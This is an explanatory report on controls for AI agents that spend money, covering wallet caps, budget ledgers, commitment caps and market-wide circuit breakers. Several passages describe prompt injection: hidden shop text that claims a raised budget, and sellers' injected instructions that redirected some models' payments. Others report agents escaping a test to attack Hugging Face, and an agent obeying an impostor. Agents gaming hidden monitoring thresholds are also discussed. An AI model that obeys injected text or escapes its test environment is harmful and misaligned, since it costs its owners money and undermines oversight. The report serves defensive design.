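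The wallet's balance is therefore a useful last limit. An agent can't spend more than the wallet holds unless the wallet refills automatically or the agent can add money to it.

### Why the limit belongs outside the model

Instead of using these controls, an owner could write "never spend more than $120" in the agent's instructions. A good model will usually obey, but it has to decide each time how the instruction applies, and it reads the instruction alongside a lot of other text. A shop's page might contain hidden text saying that the owner has raised the budget to $1,500. Even without an attacker, an agent can misread a response as permission to spend, or it can pay twice because of an unexpected retry, according to AWS.

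A wallet or card issuer compares the payment amount with the spending limit it has on record. Hidden text may cause the model to treat its budget as $1,500, but if the wallet's recorded limit is still $120, it rejects any payment above that amount. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* makes the same argument and recommends starting with a small budget and raising it as the agent proves reliable.

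Like advertising budgets and cloud caps, a spending limit works only if the agent can't edit it. AP2's approval screen gives some protection because no language model runs it, but the agent still drafts what the screen shows.

Instructions are useful for requirements that a wallet can't check. An owner can't turn "wide fit, for road running, from a shop that accepts returns" into a spending rule, so they have to rely on the agent's judgement.

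### Tests with agents that buy

In Anthropic's Project Vend (2025), the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The business started with roughly $1,000 and ended with less than $800, and the model lost this money without exceeding its budget. The sharpest fall came after it bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

Microsoft researchers tested a larger group in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. When dishonest sellers injected instructions into their messages, some models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to those sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. A cap on amounts would have limited this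 loss, and a list of approved recipients would have prevented it.

People may not notice when an agent gets them a poor deal, even with real money. In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend, and completed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. When two models were compared, the stronger one got prices that were better by $2 to $3 an item on average, on goods that mostly cost under $20. People with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger one did.

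Newer models probably choose better and resist more attacks, but the results still show which losses an amount cap does not prevent. The metal cubes, the hasty choices and the slightly bad prices would all have passed AP2's checks.

### Who pays for the wrong shoes?

Cards and stablecoins differ most when something goes wrong with a purchase. A cardholder can dispute a charge if the goods never arrived or didn't match their description, and the issuer can take the money back from the shop. A stablecoin transfer is final once the blockchain has recorded it, so the buyer has to ask the seller for a refund. Stripe's *Machine payments* says that sellers can issue refunds for these payments, but it doesn't mention any requirement that they do so. The difference matters much more for a $119 pair of shoes than for 4 cents' worth of data.

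A card dispute doesn't help much either if the shoes are as described and the agent chose badly. The shop has done what it promised, and the mandate proves that the order met the user's conditions.

The first version of AP2 included a table of evidence for disputes. If the user approved a cart containing the wrong item, the signed cart is evidence against the user. If the agent broke the terms of the intent mandate, comparing the mandate with the order will show it. AP2 describes the table as a guide because each payment network sets its own liability rules. A purchase that satisfies the mandate but disappoints the user fits neither case, because the order matches what the user authorized. The user would normally bear the loss unless the shop accepts a return or the agent's provider chooses to pay.

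The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. Federal rules for debit cards and bank transfers don't count a payment as unauthorized if the customer gave the means of payment to the person who made it and hadn't yet told the bank to stop that person's payments. Those rules were written about people, and courts may have to decide how far they cover software. But a customer who deliberately gave an agent a $120 limit would find it hard to argue that a $119 purchase was unauthorized.

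Since 1 January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Someone suing over an agent's purchase would still have to show that the provider was at fault. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are as responsible for their AI agents' dealings with customers as for those of their staff. This helps buyers who were misled by a shop's agent, but not buyers whose own agent chose badly.

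Consumers in the EU and the UK have a simpler remedy, because they can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. That would solve the shoe problem for the price of return postage. The right doesn't cover concert tickets for a fixed date, so an agent that buys them needs tighter conditions or a person's approval.

### What agents have paid for so far

The best public figures are for x402, because its payments appear on public blockchains. Visa put x402's total since May 2025 at about $15.0 million over 109.6 million payments, an average of about 14 cents. MPP settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

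Monthly x402 volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate. The number of payments later recovered more than their value. Cryptopolitan counted 8.7 million transfers in the week of 17 August 2026, the most of any week that year up to then, totaling only $367,950, or about 4 cents each.

Payments above $1 made up about 95% of total payment value by early 2026, according to Chainalysis data reported by crypto.news, though they were a minority of payments. A wallet cap of $1 per payment would therefore block most of the value while letting most payments through.

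Even these totals overstate what agents buy. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million reported, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wallets that were paying themselves or passing money in circles. a16z crypto invests in cryptocurrency companies, so it had little reason to choose the lowest number. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) concluded in September that most x402 volume doesn't come from agents and that much of it isn't commerce.

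Agents' card purchases are harder to count because they run through the same systems as all other card purchases. In March 2026, the lenders Affirm and Klarna announced that they were using Stripe's tokens (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). *Shared Payment Tokens*, a guide from the billing company Lago, still describes the tokens as a public preview.

Some early designs have already changed. AP2 replaced its intent and cart mandates within about a year of its launch. In March 2026, OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout, which had completed purchases inside ChatGPT, and let merchants use their own checkouts instead.

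## Keeping one budget intact across retries, parallel tasks and sub-agents

A wallet cap works only if the software counts every dollar once. This is easy when an agent makes one payment at a time and always gets a reply. It is harder when the agent runs several tasks at once, retries a payment that seems to have failed, or hands part of the work to other agents, because two payments can then draw on the same money.

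Suppose an agent has a $100 budget and starts two shopping tasks. Both tasks read the remaining budget at the same moment, and each finds $100 and buys something for $80. The agent has now spent $160, although each task checked the budget first.

A reservation that checks the balance and sets the money aside in one step prevents this. The first task reserves $80, which leaves $20, so the budget ledger rejects the second task's reservation. If the shop then charges only $74, the ledger returns the other $6, leaving $26 available.

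In Khan's test of sub-agents sharing a budget, a version without a lock overspent in all 30 runs, and a version with a properly locked counter overspent in none. With Khan's own tool, written in the programming language Rust, a program that uses a budget after handing it to another agent won't compile. The tool was no better than the locked counter at preventing overspending, but a programmer can forget to add a lock. In Khan's catalogue of 110 public bug reports and feature requests about agents' budgets, 27 concern retry loops and 11 concern delegation to several agents. Two raters agreed only moderately on these categories, and the catalogue can't show how common the problems are.

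### An experiment with a $100 limit

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) tested a budget check on payments for data. A program requests the data, receives a price, as in x402, and then asks to pay. The software refuses any payment that is above $10 or would take the day's total past $100. If the software accepts the payment, the program receives a token that it can exchange for the data once. The payments imitated UPI, India's instant bank transfer system, but no real money moved.

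A script ran six scenarios with and without the spending policy, starting each one with a fresh budget. Every paid request cost $10. The researchers ran each scenario twice, and the results for one run were:

| Scenario | Requests | Spent without policy | Spent with policy | Succeeded with policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal use | 20 | $200 | $100 | 10 |
| Overspending | 15 | $150 | $100 | 10 |
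| Reused tokens | 10 | $100 | $100 | 0 |
| Invalid tokens | 10 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Token expiry | 5 | $50 | $50 | 5 |
| Repeated payment requests | 5 | $50 | $50 | 5 |

Spending fell from $550 to $400, or 27.3%. The paper reports a success rate of 52.8% with the policy and says the system blocked the other requests on purpose. That rate is an unweighted average across the six scenarios; of all 65 requests, 30 succeeded, or 46%. Of the 35 blocked requests, 20 used spent or invalid tokens, which the system also rejected without the policy. The budget blocked the other 15.

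In the experiment, the check worked when requests came one after another. The 27.3% saving is a poor guide to what such a policy would save elsewhere, because it follows from the number of requests in the script. The same policy would have cut spending by 70% if the normal scenario had contained 100 requests instead of 20, and would have saved nothing if every scenario had contained ten or fewer. The experiment also can't show whether the blocked requests, which included half of those in the "normal" scenario, were wasteful.

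It didn't test simultaneous requests either. According to the paper, the policy check adds up payments that have settled, and the software records the new payment in a later step. A lock protects that later step. If the lock doesn't also cover the check, two $10 requests that arrive together when $90 has been spent could both pass, bringing the total to $110.

### When no reply arrives

Agents often repeat an action when they don't know whether it worked. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, gave three families of models 282 risky actions, such as payments, and deliberately made the outcome of each uncertain. The agents proposed the same action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost and 46% after a timeout. Repeats should be much rarer in ordinary use, where outcomes are usually clear.

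A single-use payment token doesn't stop an agent from making the same payment twice. If a $500 transfer succeeds but the confirmation is lost, the agent can ask again and receive a new token for a second $500. One research system instead keeps a lasting record of what the user approved and how many times it may happen. A repeated request maps to the same record, and any retry carries the same identifying number (an idempotency key), so the recipient can recognise it and return the earlier result. If the recipient ignores the key, the system can still limit how many payments it approves, but it can't rule out a double charge.

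The software also has to recognise when differently worded requests are for the same action. With rules written for each tool, it missed 0.9% of equivalent requests, down from 13.9%.

A harder problem is what to do with the reserved money while the outcome is unknown. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a budget can be overspent without a duplicate payment. Suppose an agent divides $200 equally between workers A and B, and B spends its $100. A sends a $100 payment and gets no reply. After a timeout, the agent assumes that A's payment failed, takes back the $100 and gives it to B, which spends it. Then A's payment goes through, bringing the total spent to $300.

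Waiting longer makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because the sender can't tell a payment that never happened from one whose reply is late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until there is a receipt, or proof that the payment didn't happen and no longer can. If neither ever arrives, the budget permanently loses that amount.

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TrustBound*, built a payment service to handle the same uncertainty. Suppose a travel business has $500 for a trip, and its hotel agent has claimed a $300 allowance. The agent requests a $200 payment and gets no reply. The business pauses the agent, but the payment may still go through minutes later.

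The service records each payment before authorizing it and marks it as claimed before sending it, so a retry can't send it twice. To close the trip's accounts, the service first stops accepting new payments. It then has to confirm that every recorded payment has either finished or can no longer happen, and find out which ones took place.

Retiring the hotel agent's allowance stops further use of it, but the $300 stays reserved because some of it may already be spent or in transit. The service releases only allowances that no task has claimed. This is safe but wasteful, because even when the business learns that the hotel charged $200, the software can't automatically free the other $100. A separate ledger in the same system reserves budget for each payment attempt.

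The researchers tested the service with a simulated payment provider and five scripted clients, each in eight situations. Clients sent between 8 and 24 requests each, but every client caused exactly eight attempts to collect money and four completed payments. Clients that asked the service to check with the provider found out what had happened in six of their eight cases, while clients that only retried found out in none.

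### Dividing the budget

An agent that delegates work can give each sub-agent a share of its budget. If it has $100 and gives two sub-agents $30 each, its own limit should drop to $40. If its limit stays at $100, the three agents can spend $160 in total.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that does this subtraction. Its budgets cover dollars, tool calls and tokens of text. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the library subtracts the sub-agent's share from the parent's budget. It also requires the sub-agent to have a limit on everything its parent has a limit on.

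An earlier version accepted negative shares, so a parent with $100 could give a sub-agent −$50 and end up with $150. The code that ran the agents also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. Sikaroudi reports both faults and fixed them in the next version. The first fault is easy to introduce because the shares still add up to the original budget, as required (150 − 50 = 100). Each share must also be zero or more, which TrustBound's ledger checks before it writes anything.

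Sikaroudi's experiments are good evidence that software can enforce a rule that models sometimes break under pressure. But the rule they tested was that an airline's agent must get a clear "yes" before changing a booking, so they didn't test the budgets.

Dividing a budget into fixed shares can leave money idle, as when a broker's limit is split among several exchanges, while a shared ledger has to be reachable for every payment. Zhu and Wang prove that no design can entirely avoid this tradeoff. If two groups of agents lose contact, both could spend the same shared dollar, so each can safely spend only money already reserved for it.

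The design lets agents return or transfer unused shares of a budget, but the software has to track where each share came from. If two sub-agents drawing on the same remaining $20 both pass their balances to a third, adding the balances would give the third agent $40.

### Calculating the maximum before the run

An owner may also want to know the worst case before starting. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, give a formula for jobs made up of several tasks. Each task has a maximum number of attempts, and a separate check, not the agent, decides when the task is finished. If a later task fails, the system may send work back to an earlier one and restore the attempts already used. The owner sets a maximum number of these repair rounds, *R*, for the whole job. The most attempts the job can make is then:

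(*R* + 1) × the sum of all the tasks' maximum attempts

For three tasks with limits of 10, 5 and 5 attempts and two repair rounds, the maximum is 3 × 20 = 60 attempts. If no attempt can cost more than $1.50, the job can't cost more than $90. The paper proves the limit on attempts, but the dollar limit also depends on knowing the most an attempt can cost.

The limit on repairs has to cover the whole job. If each task had its own limit, and a repair reset the other task's limit, two tasks could send work back to each other forever.

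### What the proofs take for granted

Zhu and Wang prove that spending stays within the budget, provided the payment gateway can enforce a maximum charge for each payment. AI models can break this condition because, as Khan notes, some providers bill for hidden reasoning text that the usual limit on a model's output doesn't cover. A reservation based on that limit can therefore be too small. Concordat has no information about the models' prices and relies on the application to charge the dollar budget correctly.

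The proofs also depend on the ledger never losing a record. If an operator restored it from an hour-old backup, the last hour's payments would be missing and the agents could spend that money again.

All payments must go through the system, too. Nandi and colleagues simulated two runs in which the service's records were identical, but one run included a payment that bypassed the service. The first run collected $2 and the second $3. Nobody could have detected the difference from the records, so the owner has to make sure that no other card, password or employee can pay from the same budget.

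TrustBound's main theorem covers which payments happened and whether more can follow, but not the amounts, so the rule that keeps the $300 reserved has been tested but isn't part of the proof. The theorem also doesn't handle refunds or partial payments. The researchers used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to compare six recorded runs of the service with their model, but they haven't proved that the service always follows it.

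*Bounded Loops* proves that anyone can detect most edits to the system's log, because each entry carries a code calculated from the previous one. The theorem is correct, but for four releases the software didn't write those codes, so the theorem didn't apply to the logs it produced.

### Delete the limit and see what fails

Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same kind of gap in a time limit. A job with a 120-second limit ran for over 300 seconds and stopped only because of an unrelated default setting. The software compared the elapsed time with the limit before each attempt but never during one.

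Their tests had missed this because the tests ran a demonstration program that took about 0.4 seconds per attempt and never came near a limit. The missing enforcement had also hidden the fact that 65 of their 69 published jobs allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, when a real agent took a median of 48 seconds for one.

They now ask of every limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" If no test would fail, nobody knows whether the limit works. When they removed the repaired time limit, a job with a two-second limit ran for 60.1 seconds and the test failed, as it should. Nandi and colleagues checked their proofs in a similar way, by removing eight assumptions one at a time. Lean rejected the altered proof each time, confirming that the proofs depended on those assumptions.

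To test the $100 budget, an engineer could start two $80 purchases together and check that only one succeeds, then remove the lock and run the test again. If it still passes, the purchases probably ran one after the other, and the engineer has to make them overlap, for instance by pausing the first task just after it reads the balance. A similar overlap exposed a fault in TrustBound. One process read a payment's status and paused while another recorded the final outcome, and the first then submitted its outdated answer. The service treated this as a conflict and could never close the accounts.

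A test's expected result should come from the rule, not from the code. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a rule that the time set aside for winding down must be less than half the limit. Their software allowed exactly half, and their test expected 30 seconds out of 60, so it passed and would have failed if someone had corrected the code. A reviewer found the error by checking the rule against a range of limits.

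Setting a very low limit is a cheap way to start testing whether a budget holds. Bartak (2026), in *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, reports that a one-cent ceiling stopped his company's runs only after estimated usage had reached 48 cents in one case and 40 in another. The company had called the ceiling a reservation in its protocol, but the software stopped runs after they had crossed it.

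## Capping promises as well as payments, and halting many agents at once

A budget that counts every payment correctly can still miss commitments, which bind the principal (the person or company the agent acts for) to pay or perform later. A general-purpose agent that answers e-mail and accepts contract terms can sign a lease, agree to a penalty for late delivery, offer customers a discount or guarantee somebody else's debt. Often no money moves at that moment, so a spending cap does not catch the commitment.

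A commitment cap limits the total the principal could owe under all the agent's agreements. It is an exposure limit applied to contracts.

### A $30 subscription under two caps

Suppose an agent may make payments of up to $50 each, and it signs up for a software service at $30 a month. The contract has a minimum term of 24 months, though the owner can leave early for a $200 fee. Each of the 24 payments is within the cap, but together they total $720.

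A cap of $50 a month would also allow this contract. It would block the payments for a second one, but might not stop the agent from signing it, especially if the first month is free. The owner would then owe money that the cap won't let the agent pay, perhaps with late fees.

A commitment cap needs a figure before the agent signs, and this contract offers several:

| What the owner does | Total cost |
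|---|---:|
| Leaves after one payment | $230 |
| Stays for all 24 months | $720 |
| Leaves after 23 payments | $890 |

The owner could owe at most $890, but only by paying $200 to avoid a last payment of $30, which would make no financial sense. Leaving is cheaper than staying only up to the 17th payment. If the agent can't cancel, the owner can reasonably count the contract as $720. Counting it as $230 would be a mistake, because that assumes somebody will notice the contract and cancel it within a month. A commitment cap of $500 would allow the contract at $230 but refuse it at $720.

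After the agent signs, the software reserves $720 and moves $30 from "reserved" to "spent" with each payment. If the contract renews automatically every 24 months, the total has no upper limit, so the software has to either refuse automatic renewal or reserve another $720 before the cancellation deadline.

### Who may sign for how much

Companies had this problem long before software could sign contracts. Many keep a schedule of signing authority. A team leader might sign contracts worth up to $5,000 and a department head up to $50,000, while anything larger goes to the board. These limits usually apply to the value of the whole contract, because otherwise a team leader could sign a ten-year lease at $4,000 a month.

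Public purchasing rules define that value more exactly. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, the estimated value of a contract includes any options and renewals. For a service contract with no end date and no total price, a public body counts 48 months of payments, so an open-ended subscription at $30 a month would count as $1,440. An agent's commitment cap could use the same convention, though actual spending would be higher if nobody cancelled within those 48 months.

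An agent can get around a signing limit by splitting a $9,000 purchase into ten contracts of $900. The directive forbids splitting a purchase to avoid its thresholds, and it requires buyers to add up similar recurring contracts over a year. Software can similarly total an agent's commitments to each supplier. That check fails if the agent uses ten suppliers, but a cap on all outstanding commitments still works. The cap also covers purchases split for an innocent reason, which a rule against deliberate splitting might miss.

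### When the law binds the owner

An internal limit doesn't always protect the owner from the other party. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal is bound if its own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, even if the principal had secretly limited that authority. Software isn't a legal person, so a court might treat an AI agent as its owner's tool instead of applying agency law directly. This would rarely help the owner, because US law already lets software form binding contracts.

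*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a company that authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, someone realizes that the figure should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

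The agent should have checked its authority again immediately before it committed. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents exchange a structured statement of the terms before committing, and that marketplaces allow a cooling-off period. A signed mandate that the seller must check would also help, because the seller could hardly claim to have relied on authority that the mandate didn't give.

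The best-known case about an AI system's promise involved little money. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, so the case doesn't establish that a chatbot can make a contract. Other courts don't have to follow the decision.

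A party can sometimes escape a deal if the other side knew it rested on a mistake. This is harder to prove when programs made the deal. In April 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left its market with almost no orders. The trading firm B2C2's program used a fallback price set for such conditions and sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled four to one in 2020 that Quoine had no right to reverse them. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known and found that he had not set the price to exploit a mistake.

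The ruling leaves an owner in a poor position when an agent accepts an absurd price from another program, because there may be nobody on the other side who knew the price was a mistake. A price band could have blocked the trades and avoided the court case.

In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets someone who makes an error when dealing with software undo the transaction if the software gave no chance to correct it, provided they report the error promptly and haven't benefited. This protects a customer who mistypes an order to a company's agent, but not an owner whose own agent made the error.

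### What AESP checks before an agent signs

Wang's proposed payment protocol, AESP, covers agreements between agents as well as payments. The buyer's and seller's agents sign the same record, which states the item, price, currency, delivery deadline and arbitrator, and whether a third party must hold the money until delivery. Before they sign, separate software reads the price from the record rather than from the agent's description, and checks it against the owner's limits as if it were a payment.

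This makes a signed promise count immediately, but the record has only one price field. A $50 limit blocks the subscription if the seller enters $720 as the price, but allows it if the seller enters $30 and puts the minimum term in the item description. A proper commitment cap would need separate fields for the term, renewals and penalties, and a rule for refusing contracts that leave them blank.

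AESP's budgets are also periodic, and the longest covers a calendar month. An agent with a monthly limit of $1,000 could sign one $720 contract every month and commit its owner to $8,640 in a year. Each contract stops counting against the budget when the month ends, although most of the debt remains. A commitment cap has to include each contract until the obligation ends.

If an action fails a check, Wang's protocol sends it to the owner for approval, and the request expires after 30 minutes by default. Large deals can be approved this way, but the protocol doesn't yet limit how many requests an agent can send, so a hijacked agent could send 50 in half an hour and the owner might stop reading them. An owner can also give an agent several policies, and an action goes ahead if any one of them allows it. A forgotten policy allowing emergency purchases of up to $5,000 would therefore override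 an everyday limit of $100.

Agents can delegate part of their budgets to sub-agents, up to five levels deep. But a parent agent can't approve a sub-agent's requests for exceptions, which always go to the human owner.

The owner can also freeze an agent, which rejects its pending requests and blocks all new actions, even after a restart. Freezing doesn't recall signed transactions, money already in escrow or allowances already granted to other programs, so the owner has to revoke those separately where possible. A frozen agent can't cancel its own contracts.

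Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorized transactions while stopping or escalating no more than 5% of legitimate ones, but has not yet published results. The planned test uses 1,500 artificial payment requests, so it wouldn't show how well the protocol handles contract terms.

### Promises without a clear price

Some obligations, such as loan guarantees, will probably cost much less than their maximum, but the maximum is the safer amount to count against the cap. If an agent guarantees a $50,000 loan that has a 2% chance of default, its owner could owe up to $50,000, but the expected cost is $1,000. A $50,000 cap would allow one such guarantee if it counted the full amount and fifty if it counted the expected cost. Those fifty would put $2.5 million at risk, and borrowers tend to default together in a recession. Brokers that discount their open orders can check their estimates against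 thousands of orders a day, but an agent's owner will seldom have that kind of data.

A shop can calculate the most a discount will cost if it limits how many times the discount can be used. An agent that offers one customer $20 off gives up $20. If it posts a $20 code that anyone can use, and 10,000 people use it, the discount costs $200,000. The shop's checkout should therefore enforce a maximum number of uses for the code.

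Other promises have no maximum, such as agreeing to cover all of a supplier's legal losses, buy from only one supplier, or keep information secret indefinitely. Such clauses are common in standard business terms, so the simplest rule, refusing anything the software can't price, would leave an agent able to do very little. Sending every such clause to a person would produce so many routine approvals that people would stop reading them.

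As a compromise, the owner or a lawyer can approve standard terms in advance. The agent can then accept contracts that match them exactly, ask the other side to add a maximum if a contract lacks one, and send only the remaining cases to a person. If nobody answers, the agent shouldn't sign.

### A circuit breaker for many agents

A commitment cap limits what one owner can lose, but agents that all stay within their caps can still cause trouble together. Reid and colleagues describe an energy market in which thousands of shopping agents switch to whichever supplier is cheapest, each making a small, authorized purchase. The supplier raises its price because of the surge, and all the agents switch again.

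Agents that use the same AI model can also share a fault. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of making a certain bad purchase today. If their errors are independent, about ten agents will make it. If the error comes from the shared model, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. Adding more agents doesn't reduce that 1% chance. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a more general version of this result. They are economists in the US Federal Reserve system, writing in their own names.

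*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for a whole population of agents. The proposal is for a future in which many specialised agents trade and cooperate inside a controlled market with guarded connections to the outside world. Monitoring software would check for a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

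The response would depend on the anomaly's severity. At first the market might raise transaction fees or limit the request rate of particular agents or parts of the market. At its strongest, the response would pause all non-essential agent activity. A halt would automatically send the anomaly for analysis, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

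A stock exchange, by contrast, normally reopens after a fixed time whether or not anyone has found the cause. Waiting for a diagnosis is better if the fault is likely to start again, but finding the cause could take a long time. Knight Capital's staff couldn't find their fault in 45 minutes, even though it was inside one firm. A timetable for partial reopening, with low limits on each agent, would keep an unexplained anomaly from closing the market for days.

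The paper gives no numerical thresholds and doesn't define "non-essential", and both are difficult to do. A tenfold rise in transactions between agents might come from a malfunction or from concert tickets going on sale, so a mild first response is sensible. Slowing purchases to a tenth of their usual rate gives people more time to investigate, and the main effect on honest buyers is a delay.

Tomašev and colleagues also want the triggers to be hidden and changeable, because capable agents might keep their activity just below a known threshold. Secrecy would also remove the visible threshold behind the magnet effect in share markets. But with hidden triggers, owners couldn't plan for a halt or check that the operator applied its rules fairly, and Amazon's sellers already complain about price checks with secret thresholds.

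### Who could operate the halt

A company can stop its own agents, and a marketplace operator can stop agents from trading on its marketplace. Nobody is in charge of the open internet, and Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared services. They add that it's unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business.

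*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines how control over a running agent is divided. The AI model's provider can stop the model from answering, but the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. The business using the agent can cut off a tool, but the program may find another. A cloud company can shut down the server, but somebody can restart the program elsewhere. None of these steps cancels orders and payments that have already gone out.

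Halting agents at the model provider would reach the most agents, but it would also stop unrelated work. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. A halt meant for faulty shopping agents could likewise cut off hospitals and programmers who use the same model.

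A business that agents are dealing with can block them, but only on its own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. Shops and payment companies could similarly refuse agents' orders during an emergency.

The law offers little guidance on coordinating these steps. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents and found binding requirements on stopping AI in only seven. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to stop a model or suspend a pattern of use after a defined incident. It doesn't specify the sequence in which to apply these measures.

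A central switch could also be attacked. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of the infrastructure and disable it or use it as a weapon. A more ordinary danger is that someone could forge a stop order. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

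Even a justified halt can do harm if it stops agents halfway through a task. A travel-booking agent may have bought a non-refundable flight but not the visa, and a company's agent may have sold one half of a hedge. The halt should allow cancellations and other actions that reduce exposure, though software can't always identify them.

### Acts that a halt comes too late to prevent

No simulation of the Google DeepMind proposal seems to have been published. The nearest thing is Nagaraj and Lee's mathematical model of monitors that watch an agent and intervene when it drifts toward danger. In the model, intervention can work against gradual, reversible harm if it is fast enough, but it can't reduce the chance of a sudden, irreversible event. If such events occur at a rate of 1% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 9.5%, however many monitors there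 are.

That result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions that the event is over before anyone can respond and that monitoring doesn't change how often it happens. The simulations confirm the formulas with illustrative numbers, so they can't show how a real population of agents would behave. The result also concerns a single catastrophic event. Knight's loss built up over millions of small trades, so even a late halt could have prevented much of it.

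The argument is sound for a single large commitment, and it supports limits that apply before the agent signs. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of removing a customer-service agent's power to make payments instead of monitoring its use.

Another option is the clearance period that Reid and colleagues suggest, during which a commitment can still be reversed. If 10,000 agents order the wrong goods and no order becomes final for an hour, a halt after 20 minutes leaves time to cancel every order. Sellers have to wait an hour before shipping, which matters little for a server or a lease. The wait would be impractical for a 4-cent database query that the agent needs immediately, but a low cap on total spending is enough for such purchases.
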